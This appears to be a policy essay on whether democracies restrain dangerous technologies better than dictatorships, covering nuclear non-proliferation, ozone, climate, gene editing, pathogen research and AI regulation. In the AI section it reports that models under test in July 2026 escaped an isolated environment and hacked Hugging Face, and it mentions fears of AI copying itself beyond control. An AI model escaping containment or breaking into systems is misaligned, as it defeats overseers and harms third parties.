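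All six formal cases were dictatorships, and five were personalist by most accounts. This could be luck, but probably isn't. If democracies made up 40 percent of the membership and were as likely as other states to cheat and be caught, the chance that all six violators would be non-democracies would be 0.6^6, or about 5 percent. Four of the six also fit Chyzh's finding, from a study of treaties in general, about personalist leaders who rule through a party. Still, most authoritarian members have never had a known weapons programme, so even dictatorships usually comply.

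The dates on which states joined the treaty show two kinds of bad faith. Libya ratified it in 1975 and North Korea joined in 1985, both after their programmes had begun by Singh and Way's dates, so their promises were probably insincere from the start. Iran joined under the Shah, nine years before the revolution, and the Islamic Republic inherited the promise. Even a partner who judged the Shah's intentions correctly would have been wrong about Iran's later conduct.

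### Other reasons for the democratic record

American protection may explain part of the democracies' good record. Many democratic members are allies of the United States, which promised to defend them and threatened to reconsider if they built nuclear weapons. Bell et al. (2023) credit American coercion or persuasion with ending programmes in West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. West Germany and Sweden were democracies at the time, while South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships, so the pressure worked on both kinds of regime.

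Governments may also treat democratic violators more gently. The board expressed concern about South Korea's experiments but made no finding of non-compliance. Ford records that by 2008 South Korea and the United States were urging all countries to end nuclear cooperation with any state that left the treaty. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments decide whom to punish partly by judging what a violator wants, and that they can infer this in part from the other non-proliferation agreements it has joined. By that standard, leniency towards South Korea was reasonable. But favouritism towards friends could produce much the same result. *The “Double Standard” of Nonproliferation* (2018) examines whether American responses to weapons programmes have depended on regime type. If they have, a list of official findings will make democracies look somewhat better than they are.

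The treaty also places an obligation on the nuclear powers, which tallies of violators rarely include. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith, and many members without nuclear weapons think all five have broken that promise. Because the promise has no deadline and no inspectors, a breach is harder to prove than a case of hidden plutonium, but the three democracies have no obviously better record on this part of the treaty than Russia and China.

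Detection depends partly on how open a state is. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty worked in North Korea's case because inspectors exposed the violation, although they could not stop the country from leaving or building weapons. South Korea's small experiments became known because its government had just accepted stricter reporting rules and disclosed the experiments. A dictatorship that ran similar experiments and kept them secret could well be missing from the table.

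### India, Israel and Sweden

India took part in the talks that produced the NPT but refused to sign, objecting that the treaty let some countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. India refused openly, but it had already made a promise to Canada, which agreed in 1956 to supply a research reactor that India undertook to use only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor. Canada had warned beforehand that it would regard this as a breach of the understanding. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which was more plausible then than it sounds now, since American and Soviet engineers were also studying explosions for digging and mining. But Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

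India's 1974 nuclear test does not appear in a count of NPT violations because India never joined the treaty, but Canada felt deceived by the test and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India's domestic checks did little to help Canada, because Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a handful of advisers and most of her cabinet knew nothing about it.

Israel's elected leaders were even more secretive. In December 1960 David Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor under construction at Dimona was for peaceful purposes. American experts visited it regularly during the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plant for separating plutonium from them. According to the dates in Way and Weeks's appendix, Israel had a weapon by 1966 or 1969. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that the United States would stop pressing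 Israel to join the treaty and Israel would keep its arsenal secret, and the American visits to Dimona ended.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, described the plant to the *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel's government has never confirmed that it has a nuclear arsenal, so voters cannot openly hold anyone to account for it. The country has competitive elections and a combative press, but these have not forced the government to confirm the arsenal, partly because there is a military censor and most of the public accepts the secrecy.

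Sweden is a better case for democratic restraint. Its defence scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in the 1950s the armed forces asked for them. Polls in 1957 found more Swedes in favour than against. But the governing Social Democrats were divided. The party's women's federation campaigned against the bomb, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had leaned towards it, did not want to split his party. In 1958 the government postponed the decision. It refused to fund research aimed at building a weapon but allowed research on protection against nuclear attack. Scientists used this research to learn much of what a bomb would require.

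Over the next decade public opinion turned heavily against the weapon, and the military lost interest because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and tanks. Sweden signed the treaty in 1968. American policy helped, as Bell et al. say, and so did the fact that Sweden privately expected the United States to come to its aid in a war. Voters did not demand restraint at the start. The government delayed because it needed to keep a divided party together, and opinion changed while it waited. A ruler who did not need a party might have gone ahead in 1957. Even for Sweden the two sets of dates differ, with Jo and Gartzke counting a full weapons programme until 1969 and Singh and Way recording only exploration.

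Argentina and Brazil also changed course, but not as soon as civilians took power. By Singh and Way's dates, both began to pursue the bomb under military rule in 1978 and continued until 1990, although civilians had replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The civilian presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries created a joint inspection agency. They later joined the NPT.

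### How much the treaty itself restrained

The most careful attempt to measure the NPT's own effect is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 6 of 13 earlier quantitative studies had linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the other 7 had found mixed results or no significant link. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

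CSIS calls this the most credible statistical estimate available but doubts that statistics can settle the question. Some states joined the treaty because they had no interest in the bomb. Others wanted one, joined under pressure from allies, and then found that inspections made it too difficult. A third group joined under one government and came to regret it under another. The data list all three only as members. States that wanted a bomb also had strong reasons to hide it, and matching cannot correct for hidden intentions. Somewhat reassuringly, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result.

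The same problem limits what anyone can infer about democracies, since many of them, such as Denmark, never sought a nuclear weapon. The useful cases are democracies that had wanted one, or at least explored the option, before they joined the treaty. By Singh and Way's dates, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia, Argentina and Brazil all fit, and none of them is known to have started again. But these are only five countries, and none has since faced a threat like the one from North Korea. South Korea faces that threat, and for several years polls have found that about 70 percent of its citizens want the country to have its own nuclear weapons. Its elected governments have so far stayed in the treaty, with American troops in the country and an American promise to defend it.

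## The record on ozone, climate and risky biology

A country that gives up nuclear weapons may leave itself weaker than a dangerous neighbour. Limits on refrigerants, greenhouse gases and laboratory work cost money and cause inconvenience, but they rarely threaten a state's survival. If accountability to voters makes governments more willing to restrict harmful technologies, the effect should be easiest to see in these three areas.

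### Promises and emissions

Neumayer (2002), in *Do democracies exhibit stronger international environmental commitment?*, compared up to 175 countries around 2000, allowing for differences in income and population. One of his measures of democracy came from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. Countries it classed as "not free" were 42 percentage points less likely than "free" ones to have signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The gap was 31 points for a treaty on genetically modified organisms and 33 points for an amendment that tightened the ozone agreement. There was no clear difference for a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. "Not free" countries also filed about 23 percentage points fewer of the reports required by the convention on trade in endangered species.

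The treaty results mostly held when Neumayer left out the rich democracies. But few of the remaining countries had any emission limit under Kyoto, so signing it required little of them. His count also includes the United States, which signed but never ratified, and Canada, which ratified and later left. His treaty figures therefore show willingness to join, and only the endangered-species reports come close to measuring compliance.

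Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, compared governments' climate commitments with their carbon dioxide emissions in 185 countries between 1990 and 2004. They scored each government's commitment from 0 to 1, based on whether and how quickly it had ratified the 1992 UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, whether it had submitted its latest climate report on time, and how often it had paid its dues on time. They scored emissions separately, on similar scales.

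Moving from China's level of democracy, the lowest on the scale, to Canada's, the highest, raised the commitment score by about 0.19. The score for emissions per person improved by only about 0.06, and there was no clear effect on how fast emissions grew. Democracies did worse on an index of emissions relative to a country's income, and they had a larger gap between their commitments and their emissions. Transport may explain some of this gap, because elected governments find it hard to restrict driving, although the estimate for transport is only just distinguishable from chance.

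Neumayer had already suggested why such a gap might appear. Voters can see whether their government signs a treaty, but they can't easily tell how much it is responsible for emissions, which also depend on economic growth and on power stations built decades ago. They may therefore reward a government for signing even if emissions don't fall.

Individual scores also show that emissions are a poor guide to a government's intentions. North Korea's emissions per person fell by 4.6 percent a year from 1990, much faster than Germany's 1.3 percent, presumably because its economy collapsed. China scored 0.65 on commitment and the United States 0.63. Democracies also differ greatly from one another, and much of the variation remains unexplained, according to *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2020).

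### Why nearly everyone joined the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Many American consumers stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Britain and France, which were also democracies and had large CFC producers, resisted strict limits for years. The prospect of substitutes then changed the politics. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years.

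The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country that refused to join risked losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got a grace period of 10 to 15 years and, from the early 1990s, money from a Multilateral Fund that industrialised countries pay for. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes China, which joined the protocol in 1991, as the fund's largest beneficiary. Members agreed to put 540 million dollars into the fund for 2018 to 2020, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

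An early study by the economist Roger Congleton found that democracies were more likely to sign the Montreal Protocol. But as Neumayer points out, 18 of the protocol's 29 members in 1988 were rich democracies, which caused most of the ozone damage, while most poorer countries were waiting to see what they would be offered. Every state has since ratified the protocol. Cheap substitutes, the trade rules and funding for poorer countries explain this much better than regime type does.

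Money also affected compliance. Industrialised countries had to stop making CFCs by the start of 1996. Russia, under its first elected president, announced in advance that it could not meet this deadline, and its CFC factories closed only at the end of 2000, after foreign donors had paid for the closures.

### The CFC-11 surprise

After 2006, governments reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate a source. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, members of the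 team attribute at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives the following estimates.

| Thousand tonnes of CFC-11 emitted per year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
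| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Nobody has produced evidence that Beijing ordered or approved the production. Yang gives a commercial explanation. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and the next year it began to phase out the legal gas that many foam makers used. Prices rose, and some small manufacturers secretly went back to CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, exposed them by buying samples and having them tested.

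In July 2018 China's delegates told the other members that the EIA had published "baseless accusations". By November they acknowledged that China's monitoring was extremely weak, and inspectors had visited 1,172 companies. UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government's own account, lists three illegal factories that the authorities shut down; two of them held about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 in total. Six companies paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan (about 200,000 dollars). Cooling Post's *Jail for company boss in first Chinese CFC11 case* reports that a court later jailed the head of an insulation company that had used 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years.

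These finds were far too small to account for the problem. The EIA's Clare Perry told Cooling Post that three small plants could not have produced the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's experts estimated. Other producers may have closed before inspectors reached them. Production may also have started falling before the crackdown, since *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) dates the fall to 2017 and 2018. But other governments did not have to take China's word that the cheating had mostly stopped, because foreign instruments measured the drop in emissions.

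Monitoring explains this outcome best. China's government, which does not answer to voters, acted within months once outsiders could measure the violation and had some means of punishing it. Japan said it might struggle to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund if recipients were still producing banned gases. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* reported that members had opened the way to financial penalties. China also had little to gain by protecting small foam companies, and it would have been harder to persuade if the gas had mattered to its armed forces.

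Regime type may help explain why the cheating lasted so long. Yang writes that Chinese enforcement relied on quotas and registration, with little independent oversight. Afterwards, ten chemical producers set up a hotline that offered informers up to 500,000 yuan, and in 2024 the government raised its penalties substantially. The treaty's monitoring also had gaps. The fall in eastern China accounts for about 60 percent of the global decline, plus or minus 30 points. Nobody has identified the source of the rest because few stations cover the remainder of Asia, Africa and South America. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty, but that overlooks Russia's missed deadline.

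### Exemptions for strawberries

Democracies have weakened the same treaty legally. Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and some of it escapes and damages the ozone layer. Industrialised countries had to phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses" that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The United States, Japan, Australia and several European countries applied for exemptions. The United States received by far the largest, for about 9,500 tonnes in 2005, or some 37 percent of its 1991 consumption. Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida were among the main users.

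Under the treaty, a tonne of methyl bromide counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. By that measure, the American exemption for 2005 was equivalent to about 5,700 tonnes of CFC-11, while the extra emissions from eastern China peaked at roughly 8,000 tonnes a year. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the American damage, because part of the methyl bromide breaks down in the soil.

A count of violations would include the Chinese emissions but not the American exemption, although the two did harm on a similar scale. Asking permission did have a real advantage, because other governments could question the American figures and bargain over them before the gas was used. The exemptions shrank as farmers found other methods, and the American ones ended after 2016. The price of substitutes and the influence of a few growers explain this case well. Democracy affected how the United States got its exemption,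 much as democracies wrote narrower terms into their alliances.

### Leaving climate agreements

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government and promised to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2009, emissions were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. The Conservative government, which took office in 2006, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister said staying in would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for credits from other countries. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, just over two weeks before the period ended.

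Canada therefore never faced a formal finding that it had missed its target. The 36 states that stayed in and had targets for the period all met them, nine by using credits to cover their excess emissions. Compliance was perfect partly because Canada, the country most likely to miss its target, had left and the United States had refused to ratify. Cost best explains Canada's withdrawal, although a change of government made it easier.

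The Paris Agreement of 2015 should have been easier to keep, since each government sets its own target and is not legally bound to meet it, but the United States has left twice. Barack Obama joined in 2016 without asking the Senate, Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again a week after returning to office, and the United States has been outside the agreement since 27 January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Leaving takes a year from formal notice, so the exit cannot take effect before 2027.

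The American system of government explains these reversals better than cost does. The parties disagree sharply about climate change, and a president acting alone can join or leave the Paris Agreement. The first exit was unpopular, with 59 percent of Americans opposed and 28 percent in favor in a Washington Post and ABC News poll in June 2017. Other democracies with more agreement between parties have stayed in, so not all elected governments have this problem. China has also stayed in, under targets it set for itself. In 2025 it promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, which many analysts considered too little.

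The same American institutions can accept a binding climate limit when industry has a substitute to sell. In September 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to ratify the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. American manufacturers had developed replacements and lobbied for ratification.

### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but carried no criminal penalties. In December 2019, after a closed trial, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

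China then added the prohibition to its criminal code. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. National ethics guidelines issued in 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

The United States effectively bans trials involving heritable changes to embryos through a provision in its annual budget. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to use its funds to consider applications for these trials, which can't legally begin without the agency. The ban lapses if Congress fails to renew it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the provision, but the full committee soon restored it. The ban doesn't cover privately funded laboratory work that stops short of pregnancy. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about 30 million dollars to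 study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

On paper, the Chinese rule is now stricter and less likely to lapse through neglect. Its enforcement is less certain, because outsiders learned little from the closed trial about which officials or hospitals had known of the experiment. Several American scientists had heard about He's plans or the pregnancy but, despite their country's openness, did not make them public. The story came out when a journalist found He's entry in a Chinese registry of clinical trials.

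Regime type explains little of countries' willingness to ban heritable gene editing. Germany has prohibited it since 1991, and Russia's health ministry said in 2019 that it was premature when a Russian biologist proposed to try it. A better explanation is that countries lose little by banning it. Few patients need the technique, since couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, and no army or large industry depends on it. That could change if wealthy parents want it and companies show that it is safe.

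### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter viruses in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In July 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that its laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous influenza virus. That October the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case reviews, which covered only a handful of projects over the next several years.

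The Biden administration wrote a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and ended it for such work in China, Iran and other countries that the US government considers a concern. The government missed the deadline. All these measures depended mainly on federal funding, so they had little effect on laboratories that did not receive it.

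China's biosecurity law, in force since April 2021, covers both private and public laboratories. It divides biotechnology research into three levels of risk. Only organisations registered in China may do research at the upper two levels, and they must obtain official approval or register the work. Experiments on the most dangerous pathogens also require approval. China has the more comprehensive statute, while the United States has changed its policy repeatedly. This comparison does not measure how carefully laboratories in either country work.

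The two countries do not differ clearly in cost or in the availability of substitutes. Both fund the research for public health and worry about falling behind in biology. Accidents and public alarm prompted many of the restrictions in both. After SARS escaped from a Beijing institute in 2004, infecting nine people and killing one, the Chinese government announced the outbreak, punished officials and issued new laboratory rules.

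Regime type has more effect on what outsiders can find out. The American agency published its own report on the anthrax incident within weeks. China has withheld information that the World Health Organization's advisory group requested on the origins of COVID-19, including early genetic sequences of the virus and details of biosafety at laboratories in Wuhan. In June 2025 the group said that most of the available evidence suggested the virus spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without the missing information.

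## Domestic rules on AI in the United States, Europe and China

Governments have not yet agreed on binding international limits for the most capable AI systems, so their domestic rules are the best evidence of what they are willing to restrict. A country can pass many AI rules without addressing the worst dangers, so the table lists the hazards each rule covers, along with its legal force and its status in December 2026.

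| Rule | Adopted | Binding? | Main hazards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Yes, for reporting on the largest models | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Revoked January 2025 |
| US: California SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Catastrophic harm from the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
| US: New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes | Same | Takes effect January 2027 |
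| US: Illinois SB 315 | Mid-2026 | Yes, with outside audits | Same | Enacted |
| US: White House accord | September 2026 | No | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, models that break into other systems | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, mass manipulation | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
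| EU: AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | Yes, once they apply | Unsafe or unfair decisions, for example in hiring and credit | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China: generative AI measures | 2023 | Yes | Forbidden political content, discrimination, loss of privacy | In force since August 2023 |
| China: labelling measures | 2025 | Yes | Deceptive synthetic content | In force since September 2025 |
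| China: human-like interaction measures | 2026 | Yes | Emotional dependence, harm to minors, forbidden content | In force since July 2026 |
| China: AI safety governance framework | 2024, revised September 2025 | No | Weapons, loss of control, misuse of open models | Current guidance |

The European Union and three American states have binding AI rules aimed at preventing mass-casualty harm. The American federal government relies on voluntary arrangements to address this risk, and China relies mainly on guidance.

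### What a president could undo

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold no known model had reached at the time, and to share the results of safety tests. Congress had never voted on the order, so Donald Trump could revoke it on his own, and he did so on his first day back in office.

State laws have proved harder to remove. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement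 that federal law already overrides parts of state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

Members of Congress have also tried to preempt state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan published a revised outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force.

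So a president could cancel his predecessor's order on his own but could not cancel California's law, as the idea of veto players predicts. But the White House sometimes got its way without a statute. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI safety bill, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

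### The state laws meet a real incident

California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York and Illinois followed with laws nearly identical to California's, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, except that Illinois also requires independent audits.

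SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose what they are doing. Ziosi (2026) defends this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while disclosures give them evidence for better ones. The approach is weakest at checking whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

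In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. People had wanted a frontier AI law for events like this, but California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now considers it a mistake to have narrowed it.

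California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he relied on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had already described it as a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled. Still, an elected official sued one of the most valuable companies in his state four months after the attack, without waiting for a new AI law. Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

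Proposals differ on how much further the law should go. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was the right start but thinks it is no longer enough. He wants outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and he wants the government to be able to block a release. He compares this to how regulators certify aircraft.

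### A promise signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team and an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee both. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, as Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains, and does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test.

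The companies have since accepted some dates, so the public will at least be able to see if they miss them. On 3 December they told the administration that they would hire auditors by the end of the year and would aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public can't check an earlier arrangement in the same way. In August the White House met leading AI companies about the rules for frontier models, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports complaints from smaller laboratories that the rulebook was secret. If voters can't see the standards, they can't punish the government for failing to enforce them.

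Federal agencies can still apply older laws to AI. The FTC has opened an investigation of several AI companies and is expected to demand documents and executives' testimony. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's new AI task force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more independence from the White House because he answers to the state's voters.

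### Europe legislates and then waits

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce that risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Act's text, like most of the state laws, does not require outside evaluations.

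Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this part. It can demand information, test models itself, order developers to withdraw them from the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. No American official has comparable powers written specifically for frontier AI.

Another part of the Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported. The Commission said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and industry had lobbied for more time. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI-generated intimate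 images and child sexual abuse material.

Europe's retreat differed from America's because the European Parliament and the member governments both had to approve the postponement, and they kept the duties in law with new dates. Foreign governments and companies had months of notice. But legislators delayed the duties just before they applied, so the duties have not yet restrained anyone, and legislators could delay them again.

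### Rules for the public and rules for the Party

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state. They must also prevent discrimination and protect users' personal data. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment before launch. A 2024 technical standard set a minimum of 2,000 test questions for companies to keep, and its list of risks began with political offences such as subversion and damage to the country's image.

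Most of that protects the ruling party, but the rules on discrimination and privacy protect the public, as do parts of the newer measures. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file. Labels help people recognise fakes. The hidden ones also identify the company that made the content, which helps the authorities trace forgeries and jokes they dislike. The rules on human-like services, in force since July 2026, respond to worries that people will become addicted to artificial companions. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* records that, two months later, California's governor signed protections for minors who use such chatbots, so an elected government and an unelected one acted on the same harm at almost the same time.

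Unlike the three sets of measures, the safety governance framework of September 2025 deals mainly with weapons and loss of control. According to QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a repost of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, the framework warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop and could copy itself beyond human control. The framework also warns that open models, which anyone can download, give more people the means to misuse AI. The essay concludes that in China talk of these risks is still more common than policy on them, though the state is starting to act.

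China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and politics, is more doubtful. It quotes an official expert who said the framework will help "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. It also doubts that Beijing will restrict open models, despite the dangers the framework describes, because these models are part of China's development strategy.

China, unlike the United States, routinely inspects AI services before the public can use them. Officials could add questions about nerve agents to tests that already cover politics. A Chinese limit on severe risks is therefore more feasible than it appears from the present rules, if the Communist Party comes to see those risks as threats to itself. Inspections of public services would still miss a model that a company or the army uses only internally.

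### What the public wanted

Most Americans favour caution on AI. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and 21 percent that it would do too much. The federal government nonetheless repealed Biden's order and attacked state laws that year. In Europe, a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025 found that 84 percent of people wanted AI at work to be carefully managed, but the rules on software for hiring and managing workers are among those the EU has postponed.

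By late 2026 American voters seemed to care more about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined two issues, and people may oppose a data centre because of electricity prices or noise without supporting the testing of AI models.

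Polls from China can't support an equivalent comparison. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, but Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. Respondents may also be afraid to criticise something the government promotes. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick tested for such fear in a 2024 study. More than 90 percent of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. The researchers also gave some people a list of harmless statements and others the same list plus one about the Party, and asked only how many they agreed with. The difference between the two groups' averages put support between 50 and 70 percent. Questions about AI are less sensitive, so the distortion is probably smaller, but nobody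 knows by how much.

### Why elected governments lagged behind

Low salience explains 2025 well. People can want a rule and still vote on prices or immigration, as Olson's theory of diffuse interests would predict. If that was the main obstacle, the government should do more once voters start to care. Some of this has happened. Since the election, more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. But Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December, and the new members do not take their seats until January.

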